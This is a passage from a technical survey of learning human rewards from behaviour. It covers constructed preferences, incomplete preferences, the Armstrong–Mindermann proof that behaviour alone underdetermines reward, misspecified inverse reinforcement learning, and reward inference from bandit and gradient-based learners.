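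Attempts to repeat the wine result have had mixed success. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that another team's supposed failure to replicate was entirely consistent with the original. Both disputes concern the prices of goods rather than the poetry, but they give reason to doubt that effects are typically as large as in the wine study.

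### Constructed or discovered preferences

Many psychologists conclude that people construct their preferences when asked about them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (2006) is the standard statement of this view. If they are right, the student has not assigned a value to the poetry reading until she hears the question, and the question's wording partly determines the value she reports. On this view, she had no reward before the question, so no amount of data could recover one.

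The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival account in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice to find them. Their first choices in an unfamiliar setting may be impulsive or confused, but their choices become consistent as they experience the consequences and have reason to care about them. If this is right, an observer could discount the early choices and learn the reward from the later ones. Researchers have built models of people who learn their preferences in this way.

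The poetry experiment supports the view that people construct their preferences when asked, because the first question still affected their answers after they had heard a sample. An experiment in which Ariely and colleagues paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise also supports this view. Participants heard a sample, named the payment they required, and often then sat through the noise before naming the next one. Those with low social security numbers continued to ask for less. Swapping the option a person chose for one they rejected can also change their preferences. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether people given the face they had rejected would later prefer it, and Wu reports that the change carried over into later choices. According to Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations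 in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, liking for the swapped-in option can rise within seconds.

The evidence that people discover their preferences rather than construct them is that they are harder to mislead about things they know. Children defend their choice of chocolate, and in the moral survey politically active people were better at catching reversed statements about controversies than reversed statements of principle. People who heard a minute of Whitman also had little experience from which to learn whether they liked it. But this pattern could also arise if people construct their preferences, since someone may construct a preference once and then remember it.

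A better test would give both halves of the class a year of poetry readings and see whether their valuations converged. If they did, it would seem more likely that the students were discovering their preferences, and an observer could wait and learn from their later choices. If each half stayed near its starting valuation, the observer would be learning which question that half was asked first. None of the experiments above ran long enough to tell.

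Practice cannot help with some experiences, even in principle. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a person who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for her, and so cannot assign it a value in advance. Becoming a parent may also change what she values. She cannot try it a few times and then decide, as she could with cafés. An algorithm that infers her reward from her choices before the birth learns the preferences of someone who did not know what she was choosing, while one that waits until afterwards learns the preferences she has as a parent. Deciding which preferences should count takes a judgement that neither set of data contains. Other parents' reports might help to predict how satisfied she will be, but they do not supply that judgement.

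### The person who asks for money

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal the reward, attributes the difficulty to how people think. In his account, a person has many partial models of the world, each with fairly clear preferences. The models work in familiar situations, where their concepts are well tied to reality. When she states a preference, she simplifies whichever model she has in mind at the time. Her "true" reward then has to be synthesised from the preferences in these models.

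He contrasts this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work together to maximise her reward, which she knows from the start. For example, the machine might ask what she really wants. She says she wants money, and when it asks whether she is sure, she says yes. If the machine assumes that she knows her reward, it has no reason to ask anything else and starts maximising money. If it assumes that she has partial models, it looks for cases in which she would have money without the things that usually go with it. It might ask how she would feel about having a great deal of money that she could not spend, while everyone despised her.

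What the machine should conclude from her answer depends heavily on whether it assumes that people know their own reward. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that she values money for its own sake and a 90% probability that she values what money usually brings. If people always know and report their reward, only the first kind of person would answer "money", so that answer raises the 10% to 100%. If nine in ten people of the second kind would also answer "money", the answer raises it only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 11%. Asking whether she is sure adds almost no information, because both kinds of person would say yes.

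Armstrong accepts that assuming people know their reward is harmless in many settings. For example, a delivery robot can trust the address it is given. The assumption becomes more dangerous as machines become more able to create situations in which a person has never had to apply her concepts.

The poetry experiment shows a weakness in his alternative. If the wording of a question can decide whether a student values a reading at all, a machine's hypothetical questions may create the preferences they are meant to uncover. Someone also has to choose the rules for combining conflicting answers. The reward would reflect more of what the person thinks than a single word does, but part of it would still come from whoever wrote the questions and the rules.

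### Preferences with gaps

Another response is to stop requiring an answer to every comparison. Economists call preferences complete if, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. One standard way to represent incomplete preferences replaces the single reward function with a set U of them. A person prefers x to y only when every member of the set agrees:

$$x \succ y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(x) > u(y) \ \text{ for all } u \in U.$$

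Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs, and her set contains two reward functions. The first, $u_1$, weights pay at 0.8 and free time at 0.2, and the second, $u_2$, swaps these weights.

| Job | Pay | Free time | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| A with a raise | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

She prefers A with the raise to A without it, but she cannot rank either against B. She does not find A and B equally good, because then any raise would make her prefer A. An algorithm that fits a single reward cannot distinguish being unable to rank two options from finding them equally good. If she has to choose between A and B and picks A half the time, it infers that they have the same reward. If the raise adds 1 to the reward of A, the algorithm predicts, with β = 1, that she will choose A with the raise over B about 73% of the time, although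 she still cannot rank the two.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers create this problem when they make annotators choose between two answers. They prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the machine, since she may choose differently when offered the same pair again. In their model, a machine helping a person of limited rationality stays under her supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants. They conclude that the machine must allow for incomplete preferences.

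A developer could start by letting annotators say that they cannot compare two answers, though some would probably use that option to avoid hard work. Sets of rewards can also represent a value that depends on how the question is asked. If a student's value for the poetry reading might be anything from −$4.46 to −$1.13, a machine acting for her could accept an offer of $5 to attend and turn down an offer of $1, because both choices are right for every value in the range. At $3 the right choice depends on where in the range her value lies, so the machine would have to ask her, preferably without first mentioning whether people usually pay.

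## A proof that behaviour alone does not reveal the reward

Suppose a person has a fixed reward, and a machine has watched her long enough to predict everything she will ever do. The machine still cannot work out her reward from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for an observer who knows the person's whole policy and exactly how the world responds to her actions. More data would not help such an observer.

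The difficulty is that behaviour has two unknown causes. One is the reward function R. The other is the planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, and which includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Standard IRL avoids the problem by assuming a particular planner in advance. Ng and Russell assumed a perfect one, and Ziebart and colleagues assumed one that makes random errors. Without such an assumption, the observer has to infer both the planner p and the reward R from the policy π alone.

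### Four explanations for a slice of cake

Take a woman who has one choice to make, between cake and salad, and who takes the cake. Here are four pairs that fit.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a helper should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
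| Indifferent, with a fixed habit | Takes cake whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Tempted | Adds 0.5 to anything sweet, then takes the highest | 0.4 | 0.6 | Salad |

The tempted woman is the kind of person her friends might describe. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three pairs degenerate, because anyone can build them mechanically from any policy. The rational pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational pair negates that reward and has a planner that minimises it. The indifferent pair sets every reward to zero and has a planner that contains the whole policy as a list of habits.

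The no-free-lunch result also follows from the indifferent planner. For any policy and any reward function, a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy will turn that reward function into that policy. Watching the woman therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Suppose she prefers one of the two dishes, and her planner is rational, anti-rational, "always cake" or "always salad". That makes eight planner-reward pairs. Four of them lead her to take cake, and she prefers cake in two of those and salad in the other two. An observer who initially considers all eight pairs equally likely therefore learns nothing about her taste from seeing her take cake.

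If a person is rational, an observer can remove much of the ambiguity by watching her in many environments. That does not work here, because an anti-rational person would choose the dish she likes least in every restaurant, and her choices would be identical to those of a rational person with the opposite tastes.

The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever policy a machine follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the worst a waiter can do is bring a dish worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a loss of 2. A waiter who knows nothing about the woman can toss a coin and lose 1 on average in that case, but no method guarantees him a smaller average loss whatever her reward is.

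### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not reveal the reward either. Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations this way, and a planner that ignores its reward looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has four steps.

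1. Every compatible pair contains the policy. A program that outputs p and R can also output π, given one more instruction: apply p to R. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
2. Each degenerate pair is the policy in a thin wrapper. The indifferent pair, for example, needs only π, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a zero. So its complexity is at most K(π) plus another small constant.
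3. Together these mean that no compatible pair, however clever, can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.
4. Any sensible pair also has a mirror image, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and adding them takes hardly any code.

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's whole policy is 10,000 bits long and each extra instruction takes 50 bits. Then no compatible pair is shorter than 9,950 bits, and the indifferent pair is at most 10,050 bits long.

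The sensible pair is probably much longer, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is, information the policy does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of experiments in which people's social security numbers influenced the prices they offered. A full account of a buyer's planner would have to include why the number affects her price for chocolate more than her price for wine, and by exactly how much. If the sensible pair is longer, an observer who prefers simple explanations will choose a degenerate pair over the true one.

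Armstrong and Mindermann make clear that this last claim is a conjecture. They support it by noting that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, that individuals change their minds about which choices are rational, and that centuries of work on rationality have produced no short procedure for separating people's aims from their errors. These observations make the conjecture plausible but do not prove it.

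### What the proof assumes and leaves open

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair takes pages, and in that language the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, but designing a language around the true pair would require already knowing that pair.

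Explanations of similar complexity can also have very different probabilities. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 10 bits makes one explanation about a thousand times as likely as another. An observer might therefore strongly favour the woman's true reward over its negative, or the reverse, but that preference would come from the details of the language rather than from her behaviour.

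Other measures of simplicity do not let the observer identify the reward either. Counting a program's running time makes little difference, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would admit mixtures, such as one in which a woman eats lunch from habit and chooses her dinner rationally.

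In physics, this kind of ambiguity is harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, explains that if two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but either one will do for making predictions. The ambiguity does matter to a helper who has to choose between bringing cake and bringing salad, because theories that predict the same behaviour can differ on which food the person wants.

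The proof concerns only behaviour, so other kinds of evidence might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, holding a hand that only a very unlikely one could beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. A reader would still have to know what the variables in the code stood for, and working out the equivalent for a brain is much harder.

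People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these did not come from observation alone. Any method that learns a reward from behaviour needs some normative assumptions, and the methods below differ in which ones they use.

### Assuming particular mistakes

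The most direct approach is to write down the mistakes people are known to make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience. Someone who discounts this way can prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

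In their main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. A nearer branch of the same chain was open when she set out. If she simply preferred donuts, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she simply preferred the café, she should have kept walking. Under a model that assumes noisy optimality, her walk can only be an error.

Some illustrative numbers show how the discounting model explains it. Let k = 1, let a donut be worth 6 to her, and let the café be worth v. At the start, the nearer donut shop is 4 steps away and the café 7. Because she set out for the café,

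$$\frac{v}{8} > \frac{6}{5}, \quad\text{so } v > 9.6.$$

Later she is 1 step from the second donut shop and 3 steps from the café. Because she went in for a donut,

$$\frac{v}{4} < \frac{6}{2}, \quad\text{so } v < 12.$$

Alice likes the café more than donuts, but not enough to walk past the donut shop without stopping. This inference requires that Alice is "naive", meaning she does not foresee her own temptation. Beth, who does foresee hers, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

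Beth's route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. If she did not know it was closed, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. Both explanations remain possible under the model, and the people Evans and colleagues showed the route to also considered both possible.

In a further test, an agent went to the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed, give or take 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Because the agent was fictional, the comparison can show only that the model makes roughly the same assumptions as people. One of these is that nobody is anti-rational, meaning that nobody aims for the worst outcome. The agents in the model range from choosing at random to choosing perfectly.

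### When the assumed planner is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans show that an observer who is wrong about the kind of mistakes a person makes can infer the wrong reward. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, because waiting slightly lowers the reward. After she has put it off for six days, a model that assumes noisy optimality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, while a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never does.

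Good predictions do not protect against this kind of error. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few details of her plan wrong could easily do worse.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied the problem in general. Suppose that the person's real planner is g and the observer assumes f. The observer then settles on a reward $R_h$ that explains the behaviour under the wrong planner:

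$$f(R_h) = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. The assumption is robust if $R_h$ is always close to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate measure closeness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because multiplying a reward by a thousand changes every number in it but no preference. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can produce very large errors in the reward.

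In the cake example, suppose that the woman takes cake 51% of the time, and that without a slight pull towards sweet food she would take it 49% of the time. An observer who assumes noisy optimality would wrongly infer that she prefers cake to salad. The distance between the inferred reward and her true reward is 1, the maximum on Skalse and Abate's scale, though the bias changed her behaviour by only two percentage points. The mistake is harmless if she barely cares what she eats, but she would also take cake about half the time if she had a strong preference and chose carelessly.

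An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examined exactly which errors each assumption can tolerate. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Supervised Reward Inference* that, under noisy optimality, the learned reward leads to the right behaviour only if the person takes the best actions most often. Someone who gives in to temptation on most days does not meet that condition.

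### Learning the planner from examples

A machine might avoid the risk of guessing the planner by learning it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated demonstrators on small grids where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some demonstrators were impatient, some short-sighted, and some over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The study included each of these types, plus an optimal demonstrator, both with and without random errors.

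The researchers used a neural network as the planner and trained it in two ways. In the first, they trained it on 7,000 policies and the rewards behind them, so that it learned how the demonstrator planned, and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more policies. The second method used no known rewards and first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Both methods assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in every task.

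The table gives the reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average over all 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Noisily optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assuming noisy optimality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
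| Network, planner and rewards learned together from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

When both methods used the network, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the network plans only approximately, and when the demonstrators made no random errors, this hurt performance more than learning the planner helped. For all six of those demonstrators, an exact planner that assumed optimality did better than either learning method, even though the assumption was wrong for the biased ones. The exact planner failed badly on some of the demonstrators who did make random errors.

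The row with 2.6% illustrates the theorem. Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the network fitted the demonstrations but learned almost nothing useful about the rewards.

Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner and train a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour, using many tasks in which both are available. In their main experiments, a simulated robot hand provided the behaviour in 1,280 tasks, and they trained the network on 10,000 states from each task, labelled with their true reward. They then tested it on inferring the reward in new tasks.

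The method worked even with very poor demonstrations. In one test, the hand only gestured towards the place where an object should go. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 for closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward and about zero for standard imitation methods. In another test, the hand reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case the point directly opposite the goal. This is close to the anti-rational planner, but the method still inferred the goal almost perfectly because it had learned from the labelled tasks that this demonstrator points the wrong way.

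This method and Shah and colleagues' first one therefore both depend on tasks whose reward somebody already knows. A researcher could create such tasks by paying people to reach a given target. But those people would know the reward, so the data would contain no examples of people acting without knowing it. Shah and colleagues also warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone who plans well for a cash prize may plan badly when choosing a career.

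Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that, where nobody can compute the true reward, people could label goals or preferences, or a machine could estimate rewards from speech and facial expressions. The learned reward then depends on labels that can be unreliable, as shown by the people who defended faces they had rejected. Shah and colleagues' other method avoids labels by assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal, but a newcomer choosing between cafés may not be.

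### Decisions under uncertainty

If a doctor treats every patient who is certainly having a heart attack and no patient who certainly isn't, her decisions don't show how she weighs treating someone unnecessarily against failing to treat someone who needs it. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that her decisions about uncertain cases do show this.

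Let c be the cost of treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the cost of missing a heart attack, with c between 0 and 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treating is the better choice when

$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c), \quad\text{that is, when } q \ge c.$$

So the doctor's threshold for treatment is c. If she treats patients with a 20% risk but not those with a 10% risk, c lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four to nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The number of decisions needed to find c to within ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, and falls as more of her cases lie near the threshold.

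Laidlaw and Russell extend this to doctors who do not decide optimally. A doctor might ignore some of the test results but make the best use of the rest. If the observer knows which results she ignores, he can still recover c exactly. Under further conditions, he can do so even if he has only a list of the sets of results she might be ignoring.

The theorem still holds, because its assumptions rule out the degenerate pairs. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than a mistake, which excludes an anti-rational doctor. They assume that the doctor minimises her expected loss among the decision rules she considers, which excludes one who acts from habit. They also assume that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. If her threshold is 20% but she believes every risk is twice as high as it is, she will start treating at a true risk of 10%. The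 observer will then conclude that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it only four times as bad.

Such a bias can even be useful if the observer knows about it. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a person near a hole, with a prize on either side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she values more.

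## Inferring payoffs from a gambler who is still learning

Once the newcomer choosing between two cafés has finished learning, she eats at her favourite every day. Her choices then show which café is better, but not by how much. While she is still learning, she compares the two, and she needs many lunches to rule out a café that is only slightly worse. How long she keeps trying the worse café is therefore evidence of how close the two are in quality.

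Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could determine a reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) answered yes for the multi-armed bandit, provided the observer knows how the demonstrator learns.

### The inverse bandit

In what Guo and colleagues call the inverse bandit problem, a gambler plays a multi-armed bandit of K slot machines for T rounds. The observer sees which machine she plays but never the payout, and must estimate every machine's average payoff, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to every payoff would not change a sensible gambler's choices, so unless the observer is told the best machine's average payoff, he can estimate only each machine's gap, which is how much less it pays on average than the best one.

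The observer can rank the machines fairly easily, because a good learner plays better machines more often, but finding the size of the gaps is harder. Many good learners play a machine with gap Δ a number of times roughly proportional to ln T / Δ². Guo and colleagues show that the observer can't work back from the number of plays to the gap without more detail. The constant of proportionality varies between machines, so the error in his estimate does not shrink however long he watches.

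He can do better if he knows the gambler's rule. Suppose she uses an upper-confidence-bound rule. In each round she gives every machine a score, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus, and plays the machine with the highest score. In the standard version, the bonus for a machine she has played n times is

$$C(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}.$$

The bonus is large for a machine she has rarely played and shrinks as she plays it more, so she keeps returning to a machine that looks poor until she has good evidence that it is.

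The observer cannot see the averages, but he can calculate the bonuses, since they depend only on how often she has played each machine. With two machines, he looks for the last time she played the worse one before going back to the better one. When she chose the worse machine, its score was at least as high as the other's. When she went back, the order had reversed. One play changes the scores very little, so they must have been almost equal, and the difference in averages must have been almost the same as the difference in bonuses:

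$$\text{gap} \approx C(n_{\text{worse}}) - C(n_{\text{better}}).$$

Say there are 10,000 rounds, and at that point she has played the better machine 9,000 times and the worse one 130 times. The bonuses are 0.05 and 0.38, so the estimated gap is 0.33. If she had played the worse machine 500 times, the estimate would be 0.15.

Guo and colleagues also give an estimator for a gambler who plays all the remaining machines in turn and permanently drops any that is clearly worse. It estimates the gap between a dropped machine and the best one as twice the margin of error the gambler was using when she dropped it.

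### Why a fast learner is hard to read

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any observer can do, even one who knows the gambler's rule. Take any set of machines that pay either 0 or 1, each with a chance of paying between 1/4 and 3/4. For each machine i other than the best, there is an alternative set of machines such that, on at least one of the two sets, the observer's expected error for machine i is at least

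$$\frac{1}{16}\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{E[n_i]}},\; 1\right),$$

where $E[n_i]$ is the number of times the gambler is expected to play that machine in the original set. Her choices cannot contain more information about a machine than the payouts she received from it, and the average of n noisy payouts has an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The estimators above come within a logarithmic factor of the limit. An observer who never sees a payout can therefore do almost as well as one who sees them all, which is a surprisingly strong result.

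The gambler wants to play bad machines as little as possible, whereas the observer learns more about them the more she plays them. With two machines, her regret is the gap multiplied by the number of times she plays the worse machine, so the observer's error is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{regret}}}.$$

The number of times the best learners play a bad machine grows only in proportion to ln T, where T is the number of rounds. To halve his error, the observer needs about four times as many of these plays, so ln T has to quadruple, which means going from 1,000 rounds to a trillion. A gambler who uses larger bonuses explores more and loses more money, but the observer can estimate her payoffs much sooner.

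In simulations with two machines, the squared error did fall roughly in inverse proportion to regret. With four machines, the payoffs of the worst machines were the hardest to estimate, because the gambler gave up on them soonest. Guo and colleagues also applied the method to battery charging, where the machines were 20 charging protocols and the payoff was battery lifetime. The data combined real measurements with physical simulations, and the estimates improved with longer sequences of experiments. Battery charging is a favourable case for the method, because an algorithm chooses the experiments and an engineer can look up the rule it follows.

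Some gamblers learn well but reveal almost nothing. Suppose one plays at random for a number of rounds fixed in advance, then sticks to the machine with the best average. Her regret per round falls towards zero as T grows, so she counts as a good learner, but the observer finds out only which machine she settled on. He can infer the size of the gaps from her exploration only if the payouts affect how she explores.

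### Recovering beliefs instead of payoffs

A gambler who has three unlucky plays on a good machine may avoid it for a while. Her choices then reflect her belief that the machine is poor rather than its actual payoff. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to infer such beliefs in each round. They argue that, without further information, beliefs are the only reward-related quantities an observer can infer from a learner's actions.

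The gamblers they study choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their beliefs. The best-known rule of this kind is Thompson sampling. For each machine, the gambler has a belief about its average payoff in the form of a bell curve, with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. In each round she draws a number from each curve and plays the machine with the highest draw. The resulting probabilities are hard to invert directly, so Petriconi and colleagues study gamblers who use an approximation:

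$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

Here $q_a$ is the probability of playing machine a, v is a function that rises from 0 to 1, such as the normal distribution function Φ, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer works backwards:

1. Estimate the probability $q_a$ for each machine.
2. Apply the inverse of v to get $z_a = (\mu_a - \kappa)/\sigma_a$.
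3. Calculate $\sigma_a$ from the number of plays. If the gambler starts with a variance of 1 for each machine and the payouts have a noise variance of 1, then after n plays $\sigma_a^2 = 1/(1+n)$.
4. Multiply each $z_a$ by $\sigma_a$ and subtract. The unknown κ cancels, leaving the believed gap:

$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 = z_1\sigma_1 - z_2\sigma_2.$$

For example, if a gambler has played each of two machines three times, both standard deviations are 0.5. Suppose v is the normal distribution function Φ, and she chooses the first machine with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Applying the inverse of Φ to these probabilities gives 0.84 and −0.84, so the believed gap is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.84.

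The calculation becomes unstable when one probability is close to zero. The table shows what happens if the observer underestimates the smaller probability by 0.0005 and overestimates the larger one by the same amount.

| True probability of the second machine | True believed gap | Estimated gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 2.05 | 2.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 3.29 | 0.20 |

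The same small mistake matters about a hundred times as much in the last row as in the first, because very different beliefs lead to almost the same behaviour once she nearly always plays one machine. If she plays the second machine with probability 0.001, there is a 14% chance that she never plays it in 2,000 rounds. The observer would then estimate that probability as zero and the gap as infinite.

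Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the gambler plays a machine other than her most-played one and the probabilities of both machines are above a threshold. A higher threshold makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use. As she settles on one machine, the share of usable rounds falls towards zero, so this observer also depends on her continuing to explore.

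### How well the inversion worked

A single play does not reveal how likely the gambler was to choose each machine, so the simulated gamblers in the main experiment updated their beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 plays. The observer could then estimate the probabilities by counting choices within each batch. Each of the 100 runs lasted 20,000 rounds and used four machines with average payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Given the exact probabilities, the method recovers the gaps between the payoffs the gambler believes the machines have, apart from rounding error. When the observer relied on counts, larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities and generally smaller errors in the gaps.

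Few real gamblers would play 500 times before reconsidering. Petriconi and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 plays of a gambler who updates after every play. Her probabilities change within each window, and the researchers offer no guarantee for this version.

Other simulations tested what happens when the observer's assumptions are wrong. When his starting variance for one machine was wrong by a factor of up to four, the errors were largest early and generally faded as the gambler gathered her own evidence. Assuming the wrong choice rule also produced errors. The researchers applied the method to gamblers using Thompson sampling, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. With two or four machines, the errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. With eight machines, an error measure averaged over all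 rounds was very small, but only because hardly any rounds passed the threshold.

Even Thompson sampling differs enough from the approximation to change the inferred gap in the two-machine example. The difference between her two draws has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so if she plays the first machine with probability 0.8, the gap she believes exists between the machines is 0.71 × 0.84, or 0.60. An observer who assumed the approximation would infer a gap of 0.84 from the same choices.

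Her beliefs may also be wrong. If she estimates the gap at 0.84 after three plays of each machine, she still gives the second machine about a 12% chance of being better. More plays would bring her beliefs closer to the truth, but they would also make her choices more one-sided, which would make her beliefs harder for the observer to recover.

### Learning a task with many steps

A driver new to a circuit has to learn what to do at every bend, and may follow a slightly different policy on each lap. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq et al., 2019) introduced this version of the problem. The observer sees runs from a series of policies and looks for a reward that explains why each policy changed into the next.

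Jacq and colleagues assumed that the learner makes "soft" policy improvements, in which each new policy favours the actions that had higher value under the old one but keeps some randomness. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* that the method also assumes every new policy is better than the last. Researchers who rank Atari play by how long the player has trained make a similar assumption. Ramponi and colleagues object that people make mistakes while learning and sometimes get worse before they get better.

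They assume instead that the learner follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to her policy would increase her return fastest. As in Abbeel and Ng's work, the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If θ is the list of numbers that define her policy, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t\, J_t\, w,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is her learning rate, w is the list of reward weights, and $J_t$ is a table showing how much a small change in each number would change each feature expectation. The observer picks the weights that best fit all the updates he has seen, by least squares.

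Suppose a driver's policy has two numbers, how hard she accelerates and how much distance she keeps. The reward has two features, speed and near misses. Accelerating harder by one unit adds 2 to speed and 1 to near misses. Keeping one more unit of distance removes 2 near misses and leaves speed unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, the observer sees her acceleration fall by 0.1 and her distance rise by 0.6. The change in distance gives 0.1 × (−2) × $w_{\text{near miss}}$ = 0.6, so the weight on near misses is −3. The change in acceleration gives 0.1 × (2$w_{\text{speed}}$ − 3) = −0.1, so the weight on speed is 1. One update is enough because the observer knows everything else exactly. If he did not know her learning rate, he could find only the ratio of the weights, since a driver with half the rate and twice the weights would make the same update.

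If she had already reached the best policy, both numbers would stay the same. The observer would still learn something, because a gradient of zero constrains the weights. But a reward of zero everywhere would also satisfy that constraint.

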